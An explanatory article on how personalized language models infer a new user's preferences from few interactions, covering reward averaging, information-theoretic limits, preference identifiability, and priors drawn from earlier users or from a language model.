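# Inferring a new user's preferences from few interactions in personalized language models

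## What is the cold-start problem for a personalized language model?

A personalized language model adapts its responses to the person using it, including how technical the wording is, how long an explanation runs, and whether it offers reassurance. To do this, it needs information about what the person wants. The cold-start problem arises when the model must respond with little or no relevant history, either because the user is new or because an existing user brings a new kind of task.

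*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li et al., 2026) describes two people who ask an assistant for the best way to treat lower back pain. One is a physical therapist who wants anatomical detail and evidence-based protocols in clinical language. The other is a patient with no medical background who wants simple steps in plain words. The best answer for one would hinder the other. Neither mentions their background or preferences, and both type the same sentence, so a model given only that sentence has no basis for answering them differently.

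### Describing what a user wants

A criterion is a feature that can differ between responses and that users can disagree about. Examples are the amount of medical terminology and the use of analogies. Correct spelling isn't a criterion, because all users want it.

A preference profile is the list of criteria a user cares about in a task, with the direction and weight of each. Li, Bose and colleagues (2025), in *PrefDisco*, a benchmark of whether models can discover preferences by asking, write the profile as a set of triples:

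$$\mathcal{P} = \{(\theta_j, v_j, w_j)\}, \qquad \sum_j w_j = 1$$

Here $\theta_j$ is a criterion, $v_j$ is the direction the user prefers on it, and $w_j$ is its share of the total importance. The therapist's profile might hold "terminology, high, 0.7" and "cited evidence, yes, 0.3". Two users can prefer the same direction but give it different weights. For example, two patients may both want plain language, but one finds jargon a mild nuisance while the other cannot follow advice that contains any. The user is indifferent to any criterion missing from the list. Most are missing, since Bose and colleagues note that a task can have dozens of criteria and a given person cares about a few.

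The system never sees the profile directly. It has a prior, which is what it believes about the user before seeing that user's evidence, and a posterior, which is what it believes afterwards. Suppose that 30% of the people who ask about back pain want a technical answer. That is the prior. Now the user mentions "L5 radiculopathy", and suppose that 80% of the people who want technical answers write like that, against 10% of everybody else. Bayes' rule gives

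$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.1} \approx 0.77$$

These numbers are invented, but a real calculation would use the same kinds of quantities. One phrase raised the probability from 30% to 77%, which was possible only because the system already had figures for how other people write. About one in four users who write that way would still want the plain version.

Researchers judge personalized systems against some standard points of comparison. The population average is the set of preferences obtained by averaging over earlier users, applied to a new user without asking anything, as when a café puts milk in every coffee because most customers take it. The generic response is what the model writes when it has no information about the user's preferences, such as its reply to the bare back-pain question. In the oracle condition, researchers give the model the user's full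 preference profile, so that it works like a tailor who has every measurement before cutting the cloth. Bose and colleagues place a method's score $S$ on a scale that runs from 0% at the generic response's score $G$ to 100% at the oracle's score $O$:

$$100\% \cdot \frac{S - G}{O - G}$$

If the generic response is rated 3.0 out of 5, the oracle 4.5 and some method 4.2, the method scores 80%. A negative score means that the method was rated below the generic response. Even a model that knows everything about the patient's wishes can write a clumsy answer, so 100% means only that missing information about the user no longer lowers the rating.

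### Why one shared reward fails two users

Developers usually teach a language model what people like by showing people two responses to the same prompt and asking which they prefer. The developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives a new response a score meant to reflect how much a user would like it. They then train the language model to produce responses that score well.

The link between scores and picks is usually the Bradley–Terry model, the rule that the probability of preferring one response to another is the logistic function of the difference in their rewards:

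$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses and $r$ is the reward. Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A response whose reward is one point higher has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is two points higher has an 88% chance. Chess ratings similarly use the gap between two players to predict the odds of each winning. Training adjusts $r$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing the average of $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$ over all pairs of a chosen response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$.

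The pairs come from all users, but $r$ has no input for who is choosing. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one user who prefers a formal response to a casual one and another who prefers the reverse. The shared reward averages these conflicting signals and scores the two responses about the same.

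Let $d$ be the formal response's score minus the other response's score. If two users cast one vote each and disagree, the loss is $-\log\sigma(d) - \log\sigma(-d)$. Its slope is $2\sigma(d) - 1$, which is zero only at $d = 0$. The trained reward model therefore gives each response a 50% chance of being preferred, although each user would choose the same way every time. If a share $p$ of the votes goes to the formal response, the best fit is $d = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. A 70/30 split gives $d \approx 0.85$, and a language model trained towards the higher score then writes formally for everyone, including the 30% who preferred the other response.

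A population in which every person wavers, picking the formal response seven times in ten, would produce the same lead of 0.85. Once the votes are pooled, the fitted score is the same whether people firmly disagree with each other or each person is undecided. A single policy is fine if everyone wavers, but it is wrong for nearly a third of users if the population is divided.

This argument rests on the formula and an illustration, and it has limits. The reward depends on the prompt, so if therapists phrase their questions differently from patients, one shared model can learn to score responses to the two kinds of question differently. Averaging causes harm when people with different preferences write similar prompts. Even then, a single answer can sometimes serve both groups by giving a plain summary followed by the clinical detail, but this doesn't work if either group wants a short answer.

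The obvious fix is to give each user $u$ a separate reward $r_u(x,y)$, but the system must then learn $r_u$ from that person's few choices. Lee and colleagues count an average of 5.7 conversations per user in PRISM, a dataset of real people's conversations with language models.

### From film ratings to free text

The cold-start problem predates chatbots and comes from recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products to customers. In *Methods and Metrics for Cold-Start Recommendations*, Schein, Popescul and colleagues (2002) used "cold start" mainly for new items, in their case films that nobody in the data had rated, and extended the term to new users in a footnote. In *Getting to Know You*, published the same year, Rashid, Albert and colleagues addressed what they called the new user problem in collaborative filtering, which finds people whose ratings resemble yours and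 recommends what they liked. This method can't match new users to similar people until they have rated something.

The direct remedy is to ask new users what they like, but some answers reveal little. Rashid and colleagues point out that knowing someone likes vanilla ice cream is of little use to a food recommender, since most people do. In a travel recommender, a question about Burkina Faso will mostly reveal that the user hasn't been there. The researchers compared six ways of choosing which films to show new users of MovieLens, a film recommender, first using old records and then in a live test with over 300 new users. In a pilot, they showed people the films that divided opinion most, which in theory reveal the most. Two users each had to look through several hundred films to find ten they could rate.

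For years, MovieLens required 15 ratings before it would personalize anything. According to *Onboarding New Users in Recommender Systems*, a post from GroupLens, the research group behind the site, this took newcomers over five minutes, and some dropped out before they reached the home page. But a system with almost no data can easily do worse than the population average, even though that average fails people who differ from it. GroupLens' *Recommending for New Users is Surprisingly Difficult* describes a test on historical data in which the researchers hid most of some users' ratings from three common algorithms. On most measures, even the best algorithm needed two or three ratings to beat a plain average of everyone's opinions, and at least four to beat an average that also corrected for generous and harsh raters. Another needed at least 13 before its predictions were more accurate than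 the plain average.

Market researchers had a similar problem with choice-based conjoint analysis, a survey technique in which respondents pick which of several described products they would buy, such as instant cameras that differ in price, styling and picture quality. The analyst then estimates how much they value each feature. When there are two products to choose from, the standard logit model of these choices is the same as the Bradley–Terry rule. People rarely answer enough questions to support a separate estimate for each person, so analysts used hierarchical Bayes methods, which supplement each person's answers with the distribution of values across the population. *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (Toubia, Hauser and Simester, 2004) added a way to adapt the questions to the respondent. Each choice rules out some combinations of values that the respondent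 might place on the features, and the procedure looks for a next question that would cut the remaining combinations roughly in half. It was tried on 354 web respondents in a study for the design of executive education programmes.

Much of this carries over to language models, but both traditions rely on a fixed list. Thousands of people have rated the same film, and the analyst chooses which camera features to ask about before the survey begins. Bose and colleagues point out that an assistant differs in that its output is free text and the relevant criteria vary from task to task.

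Because a language model produces free text, hardly anyone else has ever rated the response a user sees. Every response is a new item, and in a cold start the user is new too. Schein and colleagues (2002) described unrated films by their casts, so that a user's taste for certain actors could carry over to a film no one had seen. Criteria can describe text in the same way, but unlike a film's cast, a criterion may not apply at all. Li and colleagues observe that visualization and analogies may matter in a physics explanation, while ethical context doesn't. An assistant therefore has to work out which criteria apply before it can infer the user's preferences on them.

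### Why long-standing users go cold again

Bose and colleagues argue that cold start returns, even for a user with a long history, whenever a task depends on preferences outside the span of earlier interactions. For example, a person might spend a year asking an assistant for help with spreadsheets and show a taste for short answers and worked formulas. If this person then asks about a parent's diagnosis, the assistant has to judge how much reassurance to offer, and the spreadsheet conversations provide no evidence about that.

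A user's history can also mislead the system about a criterion that the history does cover. Li and colleagues imagine a user, Alice, who asks the same medical question twice. She wants dense terminology when studying for an exam, but plain words when she is having a medical emergency, so they define a profile for each combination of person and problem. Alice's case is arguably worse than the spreadsheet user's, because a gap in the record leaves the system uncertain, while a record full of exam revision makes it confident about the wrong preference. Alice is hypothetical, though, and the benchmark's simulated users have context-dependent preferences by design. Li and colleagues cite psychological research for the idea that people's priorities shift with context, but how often real users reverse their preferences like this is a separate question.

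Sometimes a user's history exists, but the system is not allowed to use it. Li and colleagues count privacy limits, along with new users, among the causes of cold start.

### Where the evidence comes from

A system in a cold start has four sources of evidence about a user: explicit statements, choices between responses, answers to questions, and assumptions based on other people.

The clearest evidence of a user's preferences is an explicit statement. For example, "Keep it simple, I have no medical training" shows both that the user cares about complexity and that they want less of it. But people seldom make such statements unprompted, and Li and colleagues add that users often cannot say what they need or what was wrong with a response.

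Choices take less effort from the user, who only has to recognize the better of two drafts, but they are harder to interpret. A therapist who picks the first draft may have liked its terminology, its length or its references, and the choice alone doesn't show which. The Bradley–Terry model also allows for the possibility that the therapist chose by mistake.

A question lets the system target one criterion. Answering takes the user's time, as it did in MovieLens, and the system has to choose a useful question. Bose and colleagues propose a method, CAPE, for making that choice.

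A model can draw assumptions from other people before the user writes anything and without any effort from the user. The other sources of information also depend on these assumptions. For example, a user who writes "I'm a physical therapist" has stated a job but no preference about responses. A model that infers "wants anatomical detail" is relying on what other therapists have wanted, but this one may want something to print out for a nervous patient.

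## How much must a system infer beyond what a new user states?

Information theory gives a way to measure how much a system has to guess about a new user. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. Each bit halves the number of possibilities, so identifying one of eight takes three bits, and one of $M$ takes $\log_2 M$ bits.

### Counting the missing bits

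Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in their paper on *FSPO*, a method for adapting a model to a user from a few choices, point out that $N$ yes/no preferences give an $N$-bit description of the user, which can distinguish at most $2^N$ users. Three choices between drafts can therefore sort people into at most eight groups, however capable the model is.

Suppose that responses can differ on 20 criteria, about as many as Li and colleagues use for their simulated users. Suppose also that a user cares about three of them, each in one of two directions. The number of possible profiles is

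$$\binom{20}{3} \times 2^3 = 1140 \times 8 = 9120, \qquad \log_2 9120 \approx 13.2 \text{ bits}$$

Fourteen perfectly reliable answers could cover that. But people misread questions and click in haste. If an answer is right 80% of the time, it carries at most

$$1 + 0.8\log_2 0.8 + 0.2\log_2 0.2 \approx 0.28 \text{ bits}$$

If all the profiles are equally likely at first, identifying a user's profile takes 13.2 bits of information. Each answer supplies at most 0.28 bits, so the system would need about 48 answers. A user who answers five questions supplies at most 1.4 bits, and the system must fill in the remaining 11.8 with its own assumptions or do without them.

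Forty-eight answers is the minimum, because an answer provides the full 0.28 bits only when "yes" and "no" were equally likely beforehand. Only 15% of these users care about jargon, so asking "Do you care about jargon?" yields about 0.15 bits. Asking whether they care about any of four listed things yields much more, since 51% do, though a longer question may produce more mistakes. The count also leaves out how much each criterion matters to the user. Ranking the three criteria by importance alone multiplies the number of possible profiles by six and raises the minimum to 57 answers.

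A free-text message can carry more than one bit of information. If a thousand jobs were equally common, a user who named theirs would supply about ten bits. But this helps a system infer the user's preferences only to the extent that people in the same job want the same kind of answer.

### Why the real requirement is smaller

The example assumes that exactly three of the 20 criteria matter to a user. Without that assumption, a user could want more, want less or be indifferent on each criterion independently, which would give about 3.5 billion possible profiles. Identifying one would take 31.7 bits, or 114 of the noisy answers. The assumption removes more than half of those bits, but Li and colleagues' benchmark can't confirm it for real people because they built sparse preferences into their simulated users.

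Preferences are also correlated. If 90% of the people who want technical terms also want cited evidence, then once the system knows a user wants technical terms, learning whether they want evidence provides only 0.47 bits instead of a full bit. In the extreme case, where everyone belongs to one of eight equally common types, three bits are enough, and the minimum drops to 11 noisy answers. The saving depends on how strong the correlation is. In the first example, one in ten users who want technical terms don't want citations, and a system that assumes they do instead of asking won't discover its mistake.

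Some of the missing information wouldn't change the response. An assistant choosing among four drafts needs at most two bits of information to pick the best one, even if thousands of profiles are still possible. Li and colleagues grade a response from 0 to 5 on each relevant criterion and add up the grades according to the user's weights. On that scale, getting a criterion with a weight of 0.05 completely wrong lowers the score by at most a quarter of a point, so the system can skip inferring it.

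### What choices alone cannot settle

In the cases discussed so far, a system could eventually identify a user's profile from enough answers. But no number of answers can distinguish two users with different profiles who would make the same choices with the same probabilities.

A user's choices may not reveal how strong a preference is. Researchers often add a "rationality parameter" $\beta$ to the Bradley–Terry model, so that the chance of choosing the first response becomes $\sigma(\beta(r_1 - r_2))$. As *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) explains, the standard approach fixes $\beta$ as the overall noisiness of people's choices. If every reward doubles and $\beta$ halves, every prediction stays the same. A patient who cares deeply about plain language but clicks carelessly therefore looks identical to one who cares mildly and clicks carefully. The ratio between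 two of a user's weights doesn't change, so the system can still trade jargon against length, but it cannot compare either with something outside the choices, such as the annoyance of another question.

Recording how long users take to choose can help distinguish those whose choices look the same. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which noisy evidence builds up at a rate $v$, the difference in utility between the options, until it reaches a threshold $b$ in favour of one of them. The probability of choosing the better-liked option is $\sigma(2bv)$, which depends only on the product of $b$ and $v$. A user with $v = 1$ and $b = 0.5$ and a more cautious user with $v = 0.5$ and $b = 1$ both choose it 73% of the time, but under the model the cautious user takes four times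 as long on average.

Echenique and colleagues use response times to recover the average preference of an anonymous crowd, assuming everyone has the same threshold. They tested this on synthetic data and on a dataset of choices between earlier and later rewards. Reading two long medical answers takes time that has nothing to do with preference, and they discuss an adjustment for such delays. The usual preference datasets don't record response times.

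A user who picks each of two drafts half the time may not care, or may care and keep changing their mind. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out what choices reveal when researchers pool them from anonymous people who must pick one side. For each comparison they define three quantities:

- $\mu$, the average lean towards one response, from −1 to 1
- $\tau$, how far people's stable leanings differ from each other
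- $\alpha$, the share of answers that would have been "neither" if the form had allowed it

Pooled choices determine $\mu$ and nothing else. The other two can take any values that satisfy

$$\alpha \le 1 - |\mu|, \qquad \tau \le 1 - \alpha - \mu^2$$

A 70/30 split has $\mu = 0.4$. Anywhere from none to 60% of those answers could come from people with no preference.

Two changes to the questionnaire fix this. Asking the same person the same question twice reveals $\tau$, because two different people disagree more often than one person contradicts themselves, and the difference between the two rates is exactly $\tau/2$. Adding a "neither" button reveals $\alpha$. With a single new user, repeating the question shows whether their answer changes, but only the button shows whether it changes because they are indifferent. Saravanan and colleagues tested this only on synthetic data built from their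 own proofs. The method also needs a fresh answer to the repeated question, but someone who remembers their first choice may repeat it.

A user's mistakes about what works for them are even harder to infer. For example, a demanding style of explanation might teach a student 80% of the time and an easy style 40% of the time. If the student confuses effort with failure, they might feel they have learned something on 20% of the occasions when they have and 60% of the occasions when they haven't. The demanding style then seems to work 28% of the time and the easy one 44%, so the student drifts towards the easy style. A student who perceived their learning accurately, and for whom the styles really worked 28% and 44% of the time, would do the same. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that no record of choices, however long, can tell two such users apart.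 The proof covers a simplified user who repeatedly picks among options with unknown payoffs and learns from what they perceive.

Biechy and colleagues also show that an observer can sometimes expose a bias by intervening. People with confirmation bias discount bad results more heavily the surer they are. If the observer makes an option fail repeatedly, an unbiased user abandons it, while a biased user explains the failures away. The test cannot detect a user who has a fixed habit of overlooking some successes but never mistakes a failure for a success, because that user sees the forced failures exactly as an unbiased user does. An assistant using this test would also have to serve the user badly by giving bad answers on purpose.

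Even a user who learns to choose well may reveal only their favourites. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a "no-regret" learner, whose average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero. In general, an observer can recover this learner's preferred action in each situation but not how they rank the others. Recovering more requires stronger assumptions about how people make mistakes.

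### Can simplicity separate preferences from irrationality?

When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this method won't recover what a person wants, even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

They describe a person as a reward $R$, which says what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. The behaviour is $\pi = p(R)$. The observer sees $\pi$ and tries to infer $R$, but for any reward, some planner produces the same behaviour. A patient who always picks the plain-language answer may like plain language and choose well, may love jargon but reliably choose what they hate, or may want nothing and act from habit.

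The last two sound absurd, but that does not make them more complicated than the others. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a thing. Any pair $(p, R)$ that fits the behaviour can be used to produce $\pi$, so no such pair can be much simpler than $\pi$. Some absurd pairs are close to this minimum because they add only a few lines to a program for $\pi$. One has a reward of zero everywhere and a planner that outputs $\pi$. Another has a reward of 1 for doing whatever $\pi$ does and a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward.

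Any sensible pair $(p, R)$, where $p$ is how a person plans and $R$ is what they want, has a counterpart $(-p, -R)$ in which the person wants the opposite and plans backwards. The two reversals cancel out, so both pairs produce the same behavior, and the counterpart is about as simple as the original. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or what counts as rational, which observation cannot supply.

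The weaker half of the argument is the claim that simplicity actively favours the silly pairs. This requires the sensible pair to be clearly more complex than the silly ones, which Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture. They argue that a sensible pair must specify the exact strength of every bias, that people disagree about what is rational, and that nobody has found a simple formula despite a very long search.

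One reply is that the sensible pair can be very complex and still be the shortest way to produce human behaviour, because that behaviour is also very complex. If people act by pursuing goals with flawed reasoning, the shortest program for $\pi$ may contain that structure, and the silly pairs would then be slightly longer.

Another reply is that the argument would also count against simple theories in physics. A physicist could put the entire history of the universe into the "initial conditions" and have laws that do nothing, yet few people distrust simple physical theories for this reason. The comparison is good but imperfect, because a physicist can often get by with correct predictions, while an assistant has to separate a person's wants from their errors so that it serves only the wants. Correct predictions don't provide that separation, since every pair that fits the person's behaviour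 predicts it equally well. The brain may also have no single part that corresponds to $R$.

Most of these replies don't rule out the reversed twin. Under a simplicity prior, each extra bit of program length halves a theory's probability. If the reversal adds three bits, the twin is still one-eighth as probable as the original, and observing more behaviour doesn't change those odds.

In practice, the missing assumption is that people tend to choose what they like better. The Bradley–Terry model has this assumption built in, which rules out both the jargon lover who plans backwards and the person who chooses out of habit. But it also makes the model treat every systematic mistake as a preference. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) describes an attempt to avoid this problem by using a person's behaviour to learn how they plan. Learning the bias could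 work better than assuming the wrong one, but it required an approximate planner, which lost far more accuracy than the learning gained. The paper recommends a middle ground between flexible learning and known human biases, which seems right for assistants too.

### What "be brief" leaves open

Asking people what they want avoids some of these problems. A user who types "be brief" has stated both the criterion (length) and the direction (shorter).

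The scope is still unclear, since the user may mean this answer, all medical answers or everything from now on. The strength is also unclear. For example, the user may or may not want the assistant to leave out a warning sign that calls for a doctor if including it makes the answer longer. There may also be exceptions, such as code that has to be complete to run. If a system considers four scopes, three strengths and the presence or absence of an exception, it has 24 readings of two words, or 4.6 bits of uncertainty if all are equally likely. In practice, some readings are more likely than others. Most people would guess that the warning should stay in, but they would base that guess on what they know about other people.

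A system has less to infer when users state where a preference applies. *RLVF* (2024), a paper on learning from verbal feedback without overgeneralizing it, uses feedback such as an instruction to give only a very brief overview when the question is about computer science. Another instruction asks for heart or kiss emojis in texts to a girlfriend, and a third forbids them in comments on male friends' posts. A model that applied either emoji rule to all messages would break the other. Even when the scope is stated, the system must still interpret it, since a question about the statistics behind a machine-learning model may or may not count as "computer science".

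General statements can also omit the feature that most affects a user's ratings. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compares the priorities that people stated in a survey with the features they rewarded when rating responses. Length, which the survey did not cover, carried the most weight. At least 7% of participants asked for shorter responses in their own words, and at least 24% asked for longer ones. These requests tracked how much weight a participant gave to length, while participants' relative priorities on the survey's seven attributes added no detectable information about it. For a new user, one complaint about an actual response may therefore be more informative about length preferences than a full set of rated priorities.

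### How much do real users differ?

If most people wanted much the same thing, a system could take most of its missing bits from the population and lose little. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, tested how much individual tastes add to a shared reward. Their method extends low-rank reward models, which describe each user by weights on a few shared reward functions. It splits the weights into a part common to everyone and a personal part:

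$$w_u = \bar{w} + \delta_u$$

Setting every user's personal part, $\delta_u$, to zero leaves one reward for the whole population. If accuracy on unseen choices then falls, the personal parts helped predict those choices.

They applied this to two datasets of real people's choices. They took 200 English-language users, with a median of 225 comparisons each, from Community Alignment, a study of 15,000 participants in five countries. They also used 1,029 people from PRISM, which asked about values and controversial topics and had far less data per person. On Community Alignment, the personal parts changed accuracy by −0.0007, with a spread of 0.0019 across runs, which is too small to distinguish from zero. On both datasets, a reward fitted to one user predicted that user's choices about as well as a reward fitted to somebody else.

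The shared part did help. It raised accuracy on Community Alignment from 64% for an off-the-shelf reward model to about 67%. It also worked on 60 people whose data had played no part in the fitting, as a cold-start system would need. Adapting to them individually gave no improvement:

| Comparisons from the new user | Shared reward only | After adapting to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
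| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

The losses at 5 and 10 comparisons are about as large as the variation between runs, so they are weak evidence of harm but decent evidence that this method had nothing to gain.

Eldagla and colleagues checked whether their method could detect personal tastes, because one that couldn't would give the same result. They created 60 artificial users with strong, conflicting tastes. In one run, each user's own reward predicted 91% of choices, against 52% for a shared reward. They also planted two opposed tastes in the PRISM data, and accuracy rose from 54% to about 83%. The method can therefore find large differences between people when they exist.

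It might still miss smaller ones. All the rewards were linear functions of one model's internal representation of the text, and in that representation "safety" and "values" pointed in almost the same direction, so two users who differed only on those would have looked alike. Restricting the test to the 37 users with at least 250 comparisons didn't help either, which makes a shortage of data a less likely explanation for the Community Alignment result.

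These results don't show what percentage of people's preferences is shared. The best shared reward gets about a third of the choices wrong, and those errors could be carelessness, indifference or personal taste that the method couldn't represent. Repeating questions and adding a "neither" button would help distinguish these causes. The failure to find personal tastes isn't proof that people want the same thing, but anyone who claims a system has learned a user's tastes from five choices should have to show that it beats the shared reward.

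## What can a system assume before the first interaction, and whom do the assumptions misjudge?

Eldagla and colleagues fitted their shared reward to data from people who had already made many choices. When a product or task is too new to have such data, a system has to take its starting assumptions from elsewhere, such as the general knowledge in a language model.

### Priors fitted to earlier users

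Hierarchical Bayes treats each person's tastes as a draw from a population. Write $\beta_i$ for the list of weights that user $i$ puts on the features of an option, such as its price. The standard version assumes

$$\beta_i \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \Sigma)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average user's weights, and $\Sigma$ describes how widely users' weights vary and which tastes go together. The analyst estimates both from earlier users' choices and uses them as the new user's prior. If the system knows something about the new user, such as their age, it can shift $\mu$ by the difference in weights that this characteristic predicted among earlier users. CAPE, Bose and colleagues' questioning method, also learns its prior from earlier users.

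Suppose that earlier users average 0 on a single preference weight, with a variance of 1, and that the new user's few choices, taken alone, point to 2 with an error variance of 1. The system averages the two equally and estimates 1. If earlier users had been more alike, with a variance of 0.25, the estimate would be 0.4. This pull towards the average removes noise for most people, but for someone whose weight really is 2, it introduces an error that only more choices can correct. A single bell curve also fits a divided population badly, as does a single shared reward. Some training methods put extra emphasis on users whose preferences are hard to learn.

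### Asking a language model for the prior

Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, replace the earlier users with a language model. They ask it about money rather than "the weight on travel time", because weights have no natural units and the model would have nothing to base a number on.

One of their datasets is Swissmetro, a survey in which travellers compared a proposed high-speed magnetic train in Switzerland with ordinary trains and cars. The prompt describes a traveller, for example a woman aged 39–54 who earns CHF 50,000–100,000 and commutes in second class. The model replies with three numbers: what she would pay to save an hour, how much extra she would pay to take an ordinary train instead of Swissmetro if time and cost were equal, and the same figure for a car.

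To illustrate the conversion into weights with invented numbers, suppose the model's answer is 30 francs an hour, or 0.5 francs a minute. If one franc of cost has a weight of −1, one minute of travel has a weight of −0.5. The method then measures each feature in standard deviations, so that the weights are comparable. If the standard deviation in the survey is 60 minutes for time and 50 francs for cost, the weight on cost stays at −1 and the weight on time becomes $-0.5 \times 60/50 = -0.6$. The prior uses these weights as its means and gives every weight a standard deviation of 1.

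Observed choices then update the prior through the multinomial logit model, which extends the Bradley–Terry rule to more than two options:

$$P(j) = \frac{\exp(x_j^\top \beta)}{\sum_l \exp(x_l^\top \beta)}$$

Here $x_j$ lists the features of option $j$. The commuter might choose between two trains, one of which costs 50 francs less but takes an hour longer. With the prior's average weights, the cheaper train scores $1 - 0.6 = 0.4$ higher, which gives it a 60% chance of being chosen. If she picks the faster one, the most probable weights move to about −0.6 for cost and −1.0 for time, and the cheaper train's chance in the same situation drops to 40%. Her implied value of time rises from 30 francs an hour to about 84. One choice can move the estimate this far because the prior is wide.

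### What the model knew about tasks and about people

Arcanjo and colleagues tested this on seven datasets of people's choices, with 100 test users from each. Six are surveys with hypothetical options, and the seventh records real trips in London. For each user, they held back three choices at a time for testing and revealed the others one by one. The language model was Qwen3-32B. The table shows the percentage of held-back choices that each prior predicted correctly before the system had seen any of that user's choices.

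| Dataset | Uninformed prior | Model knows the task | Model knows the task and the user | Fitted to earlier users | Fitted, with user characteristics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swissmetro | 25.8 | 55.8 | 62.5 | 68.5 | 70.3 |
| London trips | 21.6 | 46.8 | 61.9 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
| Cars, US | 33.6 | 56.5 | 52.3 | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Cars, China | 36.3 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 50.5 | 50.1 |
| Electric cars | 48.5 | 55.9 | 53.5 | 65.8 | 66.0 |
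| Beer | 35.1 | 40.6 | 48.2 | 46.1 | 54.0 |
| Credit cards | 51.0 | 65.9 | 62.7 | 74.1 | 74.5 |

The uninformed prior is centred on zero, so it favours no feature in advance. The model given information about the task and the user beat it on all seven datasets, by margins ranging from 5 points on electric cars to 40 on London trips, and every difference was statistically significant. The two largest gains, on London trips and Swissmetro, slightly overstate the model's advantage because the uninformed prior did worse there than random guessing, which would score 25% and 35% respectively.

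Knowing the task improved accuracy more than knowing the user's characteristics did on every dataset except beer. On Swissmetro, the phrase "a Swiss intercity traveller" alone accounted for 30 of the model's 37 points of improvement. Adding the user's characteristics raised accuracy significantly on Swissmetro, London trips and beer. It lowered accuracy on the other four datasets, but only the 3.2-point loss on credit cards is significant after correction for multiple tests.

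The fitted priors suggest why giving the language model a user's characteristics sometimes hurts. When an analyst can learn from real choices how characteristics relate to preferences, the same facts improve predictions by about 7 points on London trips, 8 on beer and 2 on Swissmetro, but by less than half a point on the other four datasets. The language model lost accuracy on those four. It may be inferring differences in preference from facts that carry almost no information, such as a credit-card customer being a 50-year-old man who earns $40,000 a year. Only one of the four losses was statistically significant, so this pattern is tentative but worth testing.

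Arcanjo and colleagues also estimated how many people a company would have to survey to get a prior as good as the model's. They scored the priors by accuracy and by log-loss, the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the system gave to the option the user chose. Log-loss penalizes confident mistakes, rising from 0.69 when the system gave the chosen option 50% to 4.6 when it gave that option 1%. By log-loss, the model's prior matched a survey of between about 6 users (Chinese car buyers) and 38 (beer). By accuracy, it matched a survey of about 6 at most, except on beer, where the estimate was 65 with an interval from 19 to 432. A company that can survey 50 customers therefore has little use for the model's prior on most of these tasks.

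The accuracy advantage over the uninformed prior also disappeared after one observed choice for London trips, electric cars and beer. For Swissmetro, US cars and credit cards, a lead of 2 to 4 points remained at the end of the test.

Earlier users' data shows what the average user prefers and which tastes go together. Knowing which tastes go together lets the system learn more from each choice. When the researchers replaced the covariance $\Sigma$ in the model's prior with that of the fitted prior, accuracy before the first choice barely changed. But after 11 observed choices on credit cards, accuracy was 77.5% instead of 70.9%, close to the fitted prior's 77.9%.

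### How sure should the prior be?

The researchers chose the standard deviation of 1 themselves. They had also tried asking the model for a plausible range around each number and using those ranges as the spread. On Swissmetro, the only dataset they tested this on, the system started with a similar log-loss but hardly learned. Its log-loss fell from 0.883 to 0.842 over six choices, compared with a fall from 0.853 to 0.624 with the hand-set prior. They had to widen the ranges about 16-fold before the system learned as fast as it did with the hand-set prior. In the one-weight example, a prior's influence is inversely proportional to its variance, so a spread 16 times too narrow gives the prior 256 times the influence it should have.

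Asking the model eight times and using the spread of its answers failed in the same way. The answers varied much less than travellers do. Repeating the question measures how consistently the model answers, and a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

### When a wrong prior slows learning

In *Jump Starting Bandits with LLM-Generated Prior Knowledge*, Alamdari, Cao and Wilson (2024) had a language model invent survey responses, then trained a recommender on them before it served any real users. This reduced early regret, the number of times the recommender picks something other than what the person chose.

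To find out when the method fails, Bayley, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Jump Start or False Start?*, repeated it on three surveys of American adults, about COVID-19 vaccines, immigration applicants and holiday destinations. They then reversed a share of the invented choices. The results below are for vaccines, with GPT-4o as the language model, and compare regret with that of a recommender that starts from nothing:

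| Invented choices reversed | Cut in regret, 1,000 invented choices | Cut in regret, 10,000 invented choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.8% | 11.5% |
| 30% | 4.2% | 7.5% |
| 40% | 2.2% | 3.0% |
| 50% | −3.9% | −7.8% |
| 70% | −7.9% | −32.4% |

When half the invented choices are reversed, they are as uninformative as coin tosses. The recommender still counts them as evidence, so it needs real choices to outweigh them. Ten thousand of these random choices did twice as much harm as one thousand.

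Bayley and colleagues also replaced some of the invented choices with random ones, and found that this never made the recommender worse than a cold start. This is less reassuring than it sounds because, with two options, a random replacement matches the original half the time. The highest rate they tested, 70%, therefore reverses only about 35% of the choices, and the recommender with reversed choices also still beat a cold start at that level.

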